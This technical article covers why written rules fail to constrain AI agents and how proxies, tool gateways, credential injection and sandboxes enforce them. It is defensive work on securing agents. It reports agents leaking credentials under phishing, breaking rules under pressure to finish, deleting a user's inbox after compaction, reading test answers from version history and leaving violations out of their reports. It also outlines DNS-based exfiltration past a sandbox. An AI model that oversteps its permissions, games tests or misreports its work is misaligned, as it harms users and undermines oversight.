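The measured 5–6% is lower than the 9.5% expected from 100 independent attempts at a rate of 0.1% each, but rounding alone could explain the difference. Anthropic gives the single-attempt rate only as "roughly 0.1%", and a true rate of 0.055% would round to the same figure and give 5.4% after 100 attempts.

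But real attempts aren't independent either, because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that each attempt has a 2% chance of success in one scenario out of 20 and no chance in the other 19. The average is still 0.1%, but 100 attempts would succeed in only 4.3% of scenarios, and no number of attempts could raise that above 5%. Repeating much the same text after it has failed also adds little to the chance of success. But an attacker who learns from failures can be more likely to succeed on the hundredth attempt than on the first. A developer therefore can't use the formula or the benchmark to predict what 1,000 attempts would do to a particular assistant, but can conclude that the risk from a persistent attacker is much larger than the single-attempt rate.

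The competing text can also come from the agent's own memory rather than from an attacker. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) examined agents whose memory contained instructions that were no longer valid. Even when the prompt explicitly prohibited an action, agents chose it in 12.9% of trials. Most of those violations, 83 of 116, came from one scenario about deleting backups, and the rate across the other four was 4.6%. The backup rule was the only one with an exception, which allowed deletion with written approval from the chief information security officer. However, that scenario's outdated text was also the only one that claimed to take precedence, so the exception may not explain the higher rate.

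In scenarios with no rule in the prompt, agents took the unsafe action in 81.0% of trials, and in 94.4% of those that involved exporting personal data. The rate was 12.9% in scenarios with a rule, but the researchers warn against attributing the difference to the rules, because they never ran the same scenario both with and without its rule.

Adding a second model as a guard doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Baracaldo describes an attack through agents' long-term memory that defeated prompt-based access rules in four agents. The attack also defeated three guard systems that relied on language models.

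### The user pastes in harmful instructions

The rate can be far higher when the attacker's instructions arrive through the user. In Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026, described earlier, the agent sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs (96%). All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the figure applies to that prompt and not to phishing in general. Repeated attempts like these aren't independent, because a prompt that works once will usually work again.

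This result is compatible with the 0.1% on Gray Swan's benchmark, because here the user had apparently asked for every step. Anthropic says a human contractor with the same script would have done the same.

Anthropic doesn't mention a written rule against sending credentials, so the exercise doesn't show a model breaking one. A rule in the system prompt might have lowered the rate, because it would have had priority over the user's message. A rule in CLAUDE.md would have had lower priority than one in the system prompt, since Claude Code delivers that file as a user message too. Anthropic concluded that only restrictions on the agent's environment would have worked, meaning network controls that block the outgoing request and file restrictions that keep the agent from reaching the credentials.

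### The rule conflicts with finishing the task

Agents also break rules when nobody is attacking them. Lee and colleagues built 97 scenarios, set in seven invented organisations, in which an agent cannot both finish its task and keep a rule. For example, a payment needs two signatures but has only one. In one version of each scenario, the user states the rule in the instruction. In another, the rule appears only in an internal document that the task points to, and the agent's tools show that the rule applies to the item. The user is away and nobody can grant an exception, so the agent can comply only by leaving the task unfinished and reporting back.

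The researchers also varied the pressure to finish. In the runs with "persistence", the agent's instructions told it to see the task through, and the harness sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. These are the average violation rates over the 12 models:

| Where the rule appeared | Without persistence | With persistence |
|---|---|---|
| User's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

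Agents had usually seen the rule before they broke it. In 98.3% of the violations of document rules with persistence, the rule had appeared in a tool result before the agent first used a work tool. A language model judged a sample of the transcripts and found that in 87 of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before acting. Agents most often cited the user's goal as their reason for going ahead. They most often broke the rule by using an emergency option when the situation didn't meet the conditions for it.

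Half of the violations that appeared only with persistence happened before the harness had sent the agent back to work, so the instructions to finish at the start of the run were enough to cause them. Developers often include such instructions because they want agents to complete long tasks without supervision. A support assistant whose prompt says "don't stop until the ticket is resolved" may therefore follow its three rules less reliably than it would without that sentence.

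*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) reports that agents rarely defied a rule right away. After repeated obstacles during a run, they began to describe a firm constraint as a negotiable guideline. When they faced the same dead end without any cues of urgency, they refused and explained that no permitted option was available.

For private data, the baseline violation rate in Lee and colleagues' results matters more than the increase with persistence. Without persistence, document rules about data leakage already had the highest violation rate of the seven categories. Persistence raised that rate by only 3.3 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

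The researchers designed every scenario with a rule to force a choice. Most support tickets don't force one, so these rates don't mean that agents break rules in a third of ordinary tasks. The averages also combine two very different groups of models. Without persistence, six models broke document rules in 50–66% of tasks, and the other six did so in 0.5–6.2%. All 12 were open models, so the results don't cover Claude or OpenAI's closed GPT models.

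Neither version put the rule in the system prompt. The user's instruction is the closer comparison, because a system prompt also gives the model the rule directly as an instruction. That favours stating the assistant's rules in its prompt over leaving them in a privacy policy for it to look up, although even the user-stated rules failed in 8.5% of tasks under pressure.

### A summary drops the rule

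When a long task fills the context, many harnesses replace older text with a shorter summary, a step called compaction. If the summary leaves out a rule, the rule stops affecting what the model does.

OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, seems to have broken a user's rule in February 2026. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026), a column for Fortune, recounts how Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, connected the agent to her email and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting her inbox. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer where it was working.

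In her account, reported in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she said the agent lost her original instruction in the process. It deleted hundreds of emails.

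The evidence for the cause is Yue's own explanation. She had also tried to delete every instruction telling the agent to be proactive but said she might have missed one, so conflicting instructions may have contributed. One incident can't establish how often compaction loses a rule, but it shows why a successful short test is weak evidence of how an agent will behave in a long run.

Yue gave her instruction in conversation, but the support assistant's rules are in the system prompt, so they should survive compaction if the harness sends that prompt in full on every turn. However, compaction may remove the facts needed to apply them. The recipient rule depends on who opened the ticket, and a summary could keep the customer's request but omit the customer's name.

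Such information can be missing from the start. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) examines actions that the user has approved and look proper to the model, but break an organisation's policy because of facts missing from the model's context. For example, a customer might have withdrawn permission for the company to contact her, but only another department's database records this. Without that record, the support assistant could follow every instruction in its prompt and still email her.

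Showing an agent the decisive fact makes harmful actions less common but doesn't reliably prevent them. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. When the fact was in a record that the task required them to open, agents reached it in every run but still took the harmful action in 39.2% or 62.7% of runs, depending on the setting. When the fact was in an email that they didn't need to open, they almost never opened it and took the harmful action in more than 90% of runs.

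### The model refuses in words but acts anyway

A developer might test the support assistant by asking it in chat for a customer's address to see whether it declines. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in chat also refuse to carry them out with tools. The researchers wrote matched versions of each request, one for a model that could only chat and others for the same model with tools. A program then checked each tool call for 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected data or leaving out a required approval.

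Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when it was given a matching request in a separate run with tools and ordinary prompting. The figures therefore don't count cases where a model refused and acted in the same reply. The wording also differed between the two runs, because the prompts for models with tools named the tools to use. All five models were from older generations, and the largest was Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024.

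In the experiment, the effect of written rules differed widely between models. Compared with a neutral system prompt, one with explicit safety constraints cut the rate of unsafe calls among previously refused requests from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 25% to 23% for Mistral 7B.

To find out why refusals fail to carry over from chat to tool use, Gupta and colleagues examined the numbers that models compute as they read text. They found a pattern that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones and is associated with refusal. In four of the five models, the pattern was weaker when tools were present, and in all five a weaker pattern predicted unsafe calls. Restoring it to its chat level prevented between 13% and 90% of those calls, mostly because the model then called no tool. The weaker pattern therefore explains only part of the failure, and strengthening it can make an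 agent less useful.

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) comes closer to measuring models that object and then act. The researchers recorded how often models executed a suspect instruction, first without a step for reflection and then after making the model reflect on it. A keyword search recorded whether the reflection flagged a problem. The results for five of the models were:

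| Model | Executed, no reflection | Executed after reflection | Flagged a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 99.3% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 16.8% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 67.3% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 84.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

GPT-4.1 mini almost always flagged the problem and almost always went ahead anyway. GPT-5.5 had only 55 valid trials, but its percentages imply that it did both in at least 22 of them. Keyword search is a crude way to detect objections, and it may have counted some text that wasn't a real objection. Still, asking the model to reflect first reduced execution to zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview but barely changed it for GPT-4.1 mini, so developers can't assume that a model will act on what it concludes.

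The support assistant's developer should therefore test what the assistant does with its tools. The developer should also check the logs of its tool calls as well as its replies, because Lee and colleagues found that agents' final reports often left out rule violations.

### A rules file tested beside a gate

Many of these experiments test a rule under strong pressure. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, a November preprint, Dhuri (2026) studied coding agents doing small programming jobs. The study compared the effect of a rules file at a security boundary with that of a gate that blocks forbidden requests. Dhuri published the hypotheses and analysis code before the experiment began.

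Dhuri tested Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode (running a DeepSeek model). The agents worked with a 278-word rules file, a neutral file of about the same length, or no file. Three of them also faced four kinds of temptation: a forbidden route next to an endpoint that rejected their requests, a destructive shortcut, a planted instruction to send out an access token, and a planted recommendation to install an unknown software package. In these tests, the rules file included an extra rule about the boundary being tested. Dhuri switched off the agents' permission prompts so that they wouldn't affect the result.

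The agents rarely tried to cross a boundary. Behind the gate, they made a forbidden request in 3 of 45 runs without a rules file and 2 of 45 with one. OpenCode made the forbidden requests in all five runs, and the gate blocked all 11 of them. The difference is far too small to show that the rules file helped.

A mistake in the experiment's script left the main question unanswered. Dhuri had planned to test the no-file and rules-file groups both with and without the gate. At the three boundaries that involved web requests, the script ran these two groups only with the gate, and the neutral-file group only without it. Forbidden requests reached the test service in 7 of the 45 neutral-file runs, and the service refused them in three of those. The agents in these runs had no rules to follow, so the results can't show what the rules file would have prevented. The missing runs probably wouldn't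 have answered the question either, because each group had only 15 runs per boundary and the study required at least 20 for a verdict.

The software-package test didn't use a gate, so the comparison was valid there. No agent added the planted package in 15 runs with the rules file or in 15 without any file, so the file could not have reduced violations.

One result does suggest that a rule can change behaviour. In all five runs without a rules file, OpenCode used an access token it found in the repository. The rules file told agents never to use a credential they hadn't received for the task. In five runs with that file, no found token reached the service, although in one of them OpenCode sent one in a request that the gate blocked. Five runs are too few to establish the effect, so Dhuri leaves it to be tested in a later study.

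The rules file also lowered one agent's score for a reason other than disobedience. One line required certain operations to check for an idempotency key, a code that stops a repeated request from taking effect twice. Another told agents to implement exactly what the task asked. Codex CLI added the key where the tasks hadn't mentioned it, and its score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. Models could also differ over the support assistant's address rule. One might refuse to confirm a customer's own address to that customer, while another might assume this is allowed.

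Dhuri concludes that the file acted as advice, which fits the results. But the results are weaker evidence for the gate than its perfect record suggests, because Dhuri knew every forbidden request in advance and could list each one for the gate to block. A company can do this for some of its rules, but it can't list every form in which an email address might appear.

### Will better models solve the problem?

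There is evidence that these failures belong to weak models and will disappear as models improve. Anthropic says that training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, although it gives a rate for only one model. In Dhuri's boundary tests, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 crossed no boundary in 60 runs. GLM 5.3 broke document rules in only 1.0% of Lee and colleagues' tasks, even with persistence. These differences matter to a developer who can choose a model.

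Newer models don't always follow rules better, however. GPT-5.5 went ahead after reflection about four times as often as GPT-5.4. In Dhuri's runs with the neutral file, Codex CLI running GPT-6.1 Sol followed a planted instruction once and added the planted package once. Larger models weren't reliably safer either. Among the five models Gupta and colleagues tested, requests refused in chat led to unsafe tool calls 23% of the time for Llama 3.1 70B, but 13% for the smaller Gemma 3 27B.

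Anthropic has found that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, often by getting around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. For example, its models have searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. Companies also give better models more access, so each remaining failure can do more damage.

A model that checks another model's actions can catch some of these failures. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a classifier reviews commands before they run. Anthropic reports that the classifier stops about 83% of "overeager" actions while blocking only about 0.4% of harmless commands. About one overeager action in six still gets through, and Anthropic recommends using the mode inside a sandbox.

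Some causes would remain even if a model followed instructions perfectly, because it would still lack facts that nobody had put in its context and might still carry out a harmful request that its user sincerely made. Even with a lower success rate per attempt, repeated attacks could still succeed. If that rate fell tenfold, to 0.01%, an attacker making independent attempts would need 10,000 instead of 1,000 for a 63% chance of success. That might be enough protection for a rule about tone, but the harness can enforce the recipient rule, so that rule needn't depend on those odds.

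## How does a custom proxy restrict an agent?

A custom proxy runs outside the agent's environment, so the agent can't edit the proxy's rules. If the rules are ordinary code rather than another model's judgement, an instruction hidden in a ticket can't change how they apply. The rules can cover only the parts of each request that the proxy can read.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer opens ticket A-101 because an export keeps failing, and the support assistant finds a mention of A-87, an older ticket about a similar fault. The model proposes a call to read A-87, and the harness turns the call into an encrypted web request to Jira.

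The network then has to deliver that request to the proxy and nowhere else. The simplest method is to put the proxy's address in environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start. Most programs follow these settings, but any program can ignore them. *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*, by simedw, describes the method that the AI company V7 uses for agents that work on its clients' data. Each run gets its own network, with firewall rules that allow traffic only to the proxy. V7 still sets the environment variables, but only to help ordinary programs find the proxy.

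V7's firewall also blocks DNS, the system that turns a hostname into a network address, because a lookup can carry data to an outside server. The proxy does the lookups instead. It refuses any hostname that resolves to an internal address, so an approved name can't be used to reach the company's own machines.

Next, the proxy identifies the agent, since one proxy can serve many agents. V7 issues a short-lived token for each run, and the agent's programs send it to the proxy with their requests. The token specifies which customer the run is for and what the run may do. For the support assistant, the harness could also record that the run is for ticket A-101. The recipient rule depends on the ticket number, which the harness should supply because a model under an attacker's influence could name any ticket.

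The proxy then decrypts the request, reads it and applies the policy. Ticket A-87 belongs to project A, so the project rule allows the request. The proxy would block a request for ticket B-12 and return an error to the agent. The developer can put the reason in the error message, for example "only project A's tickets are available", which may keep the model from trying the same thing again.

For A-87, the proxy adds the real Jira credential and forwards the request. Jira returns the ticket, including the email address of the customer who opened it, and the proxy can remove that address before passing the ticket to the agent. The proxy then logs the time, the run, the request and the decision. Refusals in the log can reveal an attack or a permission that the developer forgot. INNOQ's developer watches Squid's log for refused connections and adds those needed for the work to the allowlist.

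### Filtering by destination

An egress proxy can work with the hostname alone. Encryption hides a web request's path, headers and body, but the hostname usually stays readable while the connection is being set up. Squid reads it from a program's request for the proxy to open a connection. *Sandbox firewall*, from Vercel, a company that hosts web applications and sandboxes, describes a firewall that reads the hostname from the start of the encrypted connection. Both pass the rest of the traffic through without decrypting it.

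With this design, a developer only has to list the permitted hostnames and force the traffic through the proxy. INNOQ's developer chose the design over an intercepting proxy because it requires no certificates.

Allowing a hostname has the drawback of allowing everything the service offers. In simedw's example, a firewall that allows the address of Anthropic's API allows every operation there, with any model and any credential. Likewise, an egress proxy in front of Jira couldn't distinguish reading a ticket from deleting it.

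### Reading the whole web request

An intercepting HTTP proxy decrypts the traffic, so it can also check each request's path, headers, body and method. The method specifies the kind of operation. GET usually reads something, POST usually creates or submits something, and DELETE removes something.

The proxy uses certificates to decrypt the agent's requests. When a program connects to Jira, it checks for a certificate for Jira's hostname, signed by a certificate authority that the program trusts. The proxy has its own certificate authority, which the developer installs as trusted in the agent's environment. The proxy can then present its own certificate for Jira's hostname, read the request in plain text, and send it to the real Jira over a second encrypted connection.

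Installing that authority takes some work because programs look for trusted certificates in different places. simedw sets five environment variables to cover them, and a program that misses the setting refuses to connect. An agent that gets this error may turn off certificate checking, and simedw warns that the code it writes can end up skipping the check too. Some programs accept only one particular certificate and may reject the proxy's even when the developer installs it correctly. Cloudflare and Vercel do part of this work for their customers. Both create a separate authority for each sandbox, so a key stolen from one shouldn't expose the traffic of another.

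The developer also has to know how each service and each client program behaves. Claude Code requests some settings when it starts, and on V7's network it could hang if the reply wasn't in the form it expected. V7's proxy now answers those requests immediately with "not found". When a model provider's connection dropped mid-reply, the agent's software kept waiting, so the proxy now sends it an error message. The developer has to deal with these problems before the agent can work, even though they have nothing to do with security.

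#### httpjail

Coder's *httpjail* documents a free command-line tool that runs one program, such as a coding agent, behind an intercepting proxy. The tool blocks every web request unless a rule allows it. A rule can be a single line of JavaScript, such as one that allows only GET requests to GitHub's API.

httpjail's rules can use a request's URL, hostname, path and method, but httpjail doesn't pass them the text of the body. The most they can do about the body is limit the size of the whole request, which restricts how much data can leave at once. httpjail could therefore block requests to delete Jira tickets while allowing comments, because the two use different methods. Jira's OAuth scopes don't make that distinction. However, httpjail couldn't search an outgoing email for a customer's address.

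Httpjail controls traffic more firmly on Linux than on macOS. On Linux, it puts the program in an isolated network and redirects all web traffic to the proxy. It also gives every DNS lookup the same dummy answer, and looks up the real address only when a request is allowed. On macOS, it relies on environment variables, so it can't control a program that ignores them.

In *httpjail*, Willison describes trying the tool with OpenAI's Codex CLI in September 2025. The agent could reach its model, but the proxy blocked its attempts to reach other addresses. His example used curl, a download program that follows proxy settings, so it doesn't show what would happen with a program that ignores them. Coder's *httpjail 0.6.1* still labels the tool experimental.

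By Coder's own measurements, a JavaScript rule takes 0.55 to 1.3 milliseconds per request. A separate program that stays running takes less than 0.1 milliseconds and can keep a record of earlier requests, for example to limit how many the agent sends per minute. Neither delay would be noticeable next to the time a model takes to respond.

#### Cloudflare's outbound Workers

Cloudflare's programmable proxy, called outbound Workers, lets the developer write a JavaScript function for each hostname. The function receives the complete request and can forward it, change it, refuse it or answer it directly. It runs on the same machine as the sandbox but outside it, which keeps delays short. The function also receives the sandbox's identifier, so it can use a different credential for each agent.

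The rules can change while the agent works. In one of Cloudflare's examples, the sandbox can reach GitHub and a package registry while it downloads code, and then loses network access before the agent starts. The same feature could give a support assistant access to the mail service only after someone on the support team approves a reply.

By default, some requests can bypass a developer's rules. According to Cloudflare's *Handle outbound traffic*, its containers don't send encrypted traffic to these functions unless the developer turns on a setting. Without that setting, a rule against DELETE requests would apply only to unencrypted requests. Requests also go straight out if their hostname is on the allowlist but has no function. Similarly, a condition in a Vercel rule, such as "POST requests to this path", selects the requests that the rule acts on, and the firewall forwards all other requests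 to the permitted hostname unchanged. To block those, the developer has to add a final rule that refuses them.

### Reading tool calls

A tool gateway checks tool calls instead of web requests. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) states that an MCP tool call carries the tool's name and arguments. *Governed MCP* (2026) states that every MCP tool call uses the same protocol method, whichever framework the agent runs on, so a single gateway can check them all.

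The request for ticket A-87 would reach the gateway as a call to the tool `read_ticket` with "A-87" as the argument. An intercepting proxy would have to work out the operation and the ticket from a web address. It would also need rules for every other way Jira can return a ticket, such as a search with results from several projects. With a gateway, the developer chooses which of those operations to offer as tools and can leave out the ones that are hard to check.

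The gateway also doesn't need to intercept anything, because the agent connects to it as if it were the tool server. The developer therefore doesn't need to install an extra certificate authority.

According to *GatewayBench* (2026), which compares seven MCP gateways, gateways also affect which tools the model receives. If the gateway leaves out the tool for deleting tickets, the model has no such call to propose. Claude Code achieves the same effect by removing a denied tool from the model's context, but a gateway can do this for many agents at once.

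According to *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (2026), systems typically allow or block a call based on who is calling and which tool is requested. This can stop the support assistant from using a payroll tool, but if the assistant is allowed to send email, it can send anything to anyone. The paper proposes also checking the call's content. In its example, a user with valid Jira permissions tries to create a ticket containing a Social Security number, and the gateway blocks the call before it reaches Jira.

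The developer has to define each tool, know what its arguments do and give the gateway any facts it needs that the call doesn't contain. The developer also has to make sure the agent has no other route to the same services, since the gateway can only refuse calls that reach it.

### Keeping the real key out of the agent's reach

Both intercepting proxies and tool gateways can hold credentials for the agent. As in two of the homemade setups described earlier, the agent gets a placeholder key, and the proxy replaces it with the real one. The agent needs the placeholder mainly because many programs won't start without a key. In *Proxies, Sandboxes and Agent Security*, the settings for this fit on one screen and list each service's hostname, the header that carries the key, the placeholder and the real key.

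An agent that works for several people with different permissions needs more than a fixed list. *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes* (Loganathan, 2026) describes how the software company LangChain handles this in its own product. The proxy gets the credential to use from a service the customer runs, adds it to the agent's request and keeps it for a set time. If that service fails or returns something unreadable, the proxy fails closed, refusing the agent's request instead of sending it without a credential.

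The main benefit is that the agent never has the key, so it can't leak the key in a reply, a log or a file, and an attacker can't copy it and use it later from another computer. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, placeholders would have left the agent with nothing useful to send.

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested credential injection in a product sold by their employer, Corvic AI. They ran code inside its sandbox and looked for the key in environment variables, files and requests to unrelated services. Some of those services echo back whatever they receive, so they would have exposed any key sent to them. All 16 checks came out as expected. A request to GitHub succeeded although the code making it held no key.

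Sixteen checks chosen by the vendor can show that the mechanism works in ordinary use, but not that it withstands an attack. For example, the researchers didn't test redirects, in which a permitted service sends a request on to another address. They reported one failure, which occurred because the product was set up to send a key in a header, while the service, a source of economic data, expected it in the web address. The request failed without exposing the key.

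Credential injection doesn't limit what the agent can do with the key. If a key can delete tickets, the agent can still delete them when the proxy adds the key. Kenney and colleagues used their own judgement to rate eight threats before and after adding credential injection, on a scale that runs up to 25. The rating for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the rating for a key with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15.

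*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a security design for agents in healthcare. In this design, an attacker who takes over an agent can use the proxy but can't get the keys. The proxy therefore also limits where the agent can send requests, how large they can be and how often it can send them.

Credential injection therefore enforces none of the support assistant's three rules, which need their own checks.

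*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes combining the two. Its broker allows the agent only particular actions with a fixed form, such as one kind of request to one service, and carries them out itself, so the agent never gets general use of a key. The paper describes a prototype and a plan for evaluating it.

Moving keys into a proxy leaves a developer with fewer places to protect, but a break-in at the proxy could expose every key at once. Kenney and colleagues cite a 2024 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and applications. The company found unauthorized access to the secrets it stored for its users' applications and advised those affected to replace their keys.

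### The three rules as a gateway policy

The support assistant has three tools: one reads tickets, one looks up customers and one sends email. A tool gateway could enforce its rules with a policy like this:

```
handle(call, run):

    if call.tool is "read_ticket":
        if project_of(call.ticket) is not "A":           # project rule
            refuse "Only project A's tickets are available."
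        return hide_addresses(forward(call))             # address rule

    if call.tool is "look_up_customer":
        return hide_addresses(forward(call))             # address rule

    if call.tool is "send_email":
        if has_address(call.subject, call.body, call.attachments):
            refuse "Remove the email address."           # address rule
        call.recipient = opener_of(ticket_of(run))       # recipient rule
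        return forward(call)

    refuse "This tool is not available."
```

To enforce the project rule, the gateway looks up the ticket's project in Jira rather than relying on the model's output. If the lookup fails, the gateway should refuse the call, because otherwise a Jira outage would disable the rule.

To enforce the recipient rule, the gateway fills in the recipient itself, as the harness could in the design described earlier. It gets the ticket from the harness's record of the run and the customer's address from Jira. The email tool must also have no CC or BCC fields, or the assistant could use them to add other recipients.

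The address rule appears three times because an address can enter the model's context through two tools and leave through the third. It is also the only rule that requires the policy to recognise something in free text. A simple pattern would miss addresses in unusual forms. It would also block some harmless messages, such as a reply that gives the company's own billing address, unless the developer exempted the company's addresses.

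The last line makes the list of tools an allowlist. If someone later connects the assistant to a new tool, the gateway blocks it until the developer writes a rule for it.

An egress proxy could express only this much of the policy:

```
if host is not "jira.example.com" or "mail.example.com":
    refuse
```

This line can't express any of the three rules, as the comparison shows:

| Rule | Egress proxy | Intercepting HTTP proxy | Tool gateway |
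|---|---|---|---|
| Project | No: every project has the same hostname | Yes, with a rule for each way to request a ticket | Yes |
| Recipient | No: every email goes to the same mail service | Yes, if it can read the mail service's format and has the run's ticket | Yes, if it has the run's ticket |
| Address | No: it can't read the content | In part: only addresses it recognises | In part: only addresses it recognises |

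An egress proxy could enforce the project rule only if the company kept project A on a Jira site with its own hostname. The middle column is also based on a proxy whose rules can inspect the request body, as Cloudflare's can. httpjail's rules can't, so they couldn't check an email's recipient if the mail service takes the recipient from the request body.

The destination filter is still useful if the assistant gets a shell. If a script tried to send customer records to another server, the gateway would have no tool call to check, but the egress proxy would block the connection because that server isn't one of the two on its list.

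## Which actions does a proxy fail to check?

A proxy can't check an action that doesn't pass through it. Security engineers use the term complete mediation for the requirement that every relevant action goes through the check. The support assistant's gateway policy could be correct and still fail to protect customers if the assistant had a second way to read tickets or send email.

Complete mediation is fairly easy to achieve for an assistant with three fixed tools, because the model can only propose calls to those tools and the harness passes each call to the gateway. Mediation is much harder once the agent can run programs, since a program can act without another tool call, and sometimes without a network request.

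### Network traffic that avoids the proxy

Some programs ignore proxy settings, so a developer who relies on those settings alone leaves the agent a direct route to the internet. The proxy can't block or log a connection it never receives, so data may have left even if the log shows nothing suspicious.

Network rules can force traffic through the proxy, but they can have gaps. simedw describes a container network with no direct route to the internet. Containers on it can still look up hostnames and may be able to reach services on the host machine. Firewall rules for IPv4, the older internet addressing system, don't apply to traffic that uses its successor, IPv6. V7 closed these gaps by adding firewall rules and turning off IPv6 on the agents' networks.

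V7's rules also drop kinds of traffic that a web proxy doesn't handle, such as the short messages computers send to test a connection. Those messages can carry data, so blocking web requests isn't enough. Name lookups are especially easy to overlook, because most programs need them before they can connect to anything. Even a setting described as cutting off the network may leave them on.

### Name lookups in AWS's "Sandbox" mode

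Amazon Web Services (AWS) had such a setting in its Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter, which runs code for agents, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. The security company BeyondTrust (2026) reported in March that code could still look up public hostnames in the interpreter's "Sandbox" mode, which AWS had advertised as "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust's researchers used these lookups to control the interpreter from outside and copy files out of a storage account they had set up for the test. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*, the environment still showed network access as off.

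BeyondTrust reported the problem in September 2025. It sells access-management software, so it has an interest in such findings, but AWS reproduced this one. AWS deployed a fix in November, withdrew it later that month and decided in December to change the documentation instead. AWS rated the problem's severity 7.5 out of 10 but said the service was working as intended, because the interpreter needs name lookups to reach S3, AWS's storage service. AWS's *Resource management* now says that Sandbox mode provides "limited external network access".

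BeyondTrust says in an update to its report that AWS closed the route on 15 April 2026, a month after the finding became public. Developers who used Sandbox mode before then had less protection than AWS had advertised, and they could not have discovered this from their own settings.

An attacker could take only data that the interpreter had permission to read. However, the default role in AWS's starter kit let the interpreter read every S3 storage area in the customer's account and every password or key in the account's secrets store. A narrower role would have protected most of that data even while the network restriction was failing.

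For complete isolation, AWS recommended VPC mode, which connects the interpreter to a private network that the customer configures. The setup BeyondTrust describes for this mode includes a DNS firewall, which can block lookups of malicious hostnames, so a customer who switches to VPC mode still has to decide which lookups to allow.

### Files, commands and coding agents

An egress proxy has nothing to check when an agent works only with local files. Suppose the support assistant has a shell and a folder of exported tickets from every project. It could delete the folder or copy parts of project B's export into a summary for project A without making a network request. To prevent the copying, the developer would have to keep project B's export off the machine or use a sandbox to restrict which files the assistant can open.

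A local file change can also lead to network activity later. InfoQ (2026) reports that in several attacks on coding agents, the agent changed files that trusted programs outside the sandbox later used, without breaking the sandbox. Those programs have their own permissions and may have their own network access, so the agent's proxy doesn't restrict them.

For this reason, NVIDIA's security testers consider two restrictions mandatory in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. An agent should be blocked from writing files outside its project folder and from changing agent configuration files anywhere. Configuration files can specify commands that run automatically, often outside the sandbox, so NVIDIA advises that only a person should edit them, by hand, and that the agent's software shouldn't give users the option to approve an agent's changes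 to them.

Coding agents make complete mediation harder because their tool calls reveal little about the actions that follow. The support assistant's call to `read_ticket` with "B-12" gives the gateway all the information it needs to apply the project rule. But when a coding agent calls its shell to run a test script, the gateway receives the command and may not receive the script. The script can then read files, start other programs and open connections without another tool call. NVIDIA points out that a check on tool calls can't control a program once it has started. An attacker can therefore get an approved tool to do what a restricted one would have blocked.

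NVIDIA recommends restrictions in the operating system, which apply to every program in the sandbox, no matter how it was started. A sandbox can't enforce the recipient rule, so a coding agent that handles private data also needs a gateway to enforce rules that depend on what a request means.

### Tools that someone adds later

An agent with fixed tools can lose complete mediation when someone gives it another tool. The gateway policy in the previous section blocks any tool it doesn't list, but some products don't. GitLab, whose platform stores code and runs agents on it, lets administrators set each tool to "Always Allow", "Always Ask" or "Always Deny". According to GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, a tool with no rule is always allowed.

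The same product gives the agent no tools at all when the service that looks up these rules keeps failing, but it allows any tool that an administrator forgot to write a rule for. If the support assistant ran under this default, a colleague could connect a tool that exports customer lists, and the assistant could use it at once.

### A sandbox that didn't start

GitLab also had a sandbox that failed open. GitLab's agents can run in automated jobs called flows. The sandbox limits each flow to a few network addresses, plus any the customer approves. It needs certain software in the flow's container and operating-system permission to create an isolated environment.

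If either was missing, the flow ran anyway. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* calls this a "graceful fallback", because the agent could carry on working. The customer's network rules did not apply, so the flow could contact any address the runner could reach. GitLab acknowledges in its guide to testing the sandbox that "A flow can run fine and still be unprotected." The job log contained a warning, but people had little reason to open a successful job's log.

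GitLab 19.6 introduced a setting named "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable". When it is on, the job fails if the sandbox can't start, and individual projects can't override the setting. However, an administrator has to turn it on.

GitLab says the setting can't guarantee isolation for projects that use their own container image or setup script, because it looks for the sandbox program by name and those projects control which program has that name. GitLab suggests also restricting the runner's network with a firewall, which would still work if the sandbox didn't.

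Cursor, the code editor, has a similar fallback. In the forum thread *Sandbox is unavailable. Falling back to allowlist mode for this session*, users report seeing that message repeatedly. A reply explains that users can still approve commands in this mode, but without full sandbox isolation. Cursor at least shows users the message, but the protection then depends on approval prompts, which can cause approval fatigue.

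### How many actions do real controls check?

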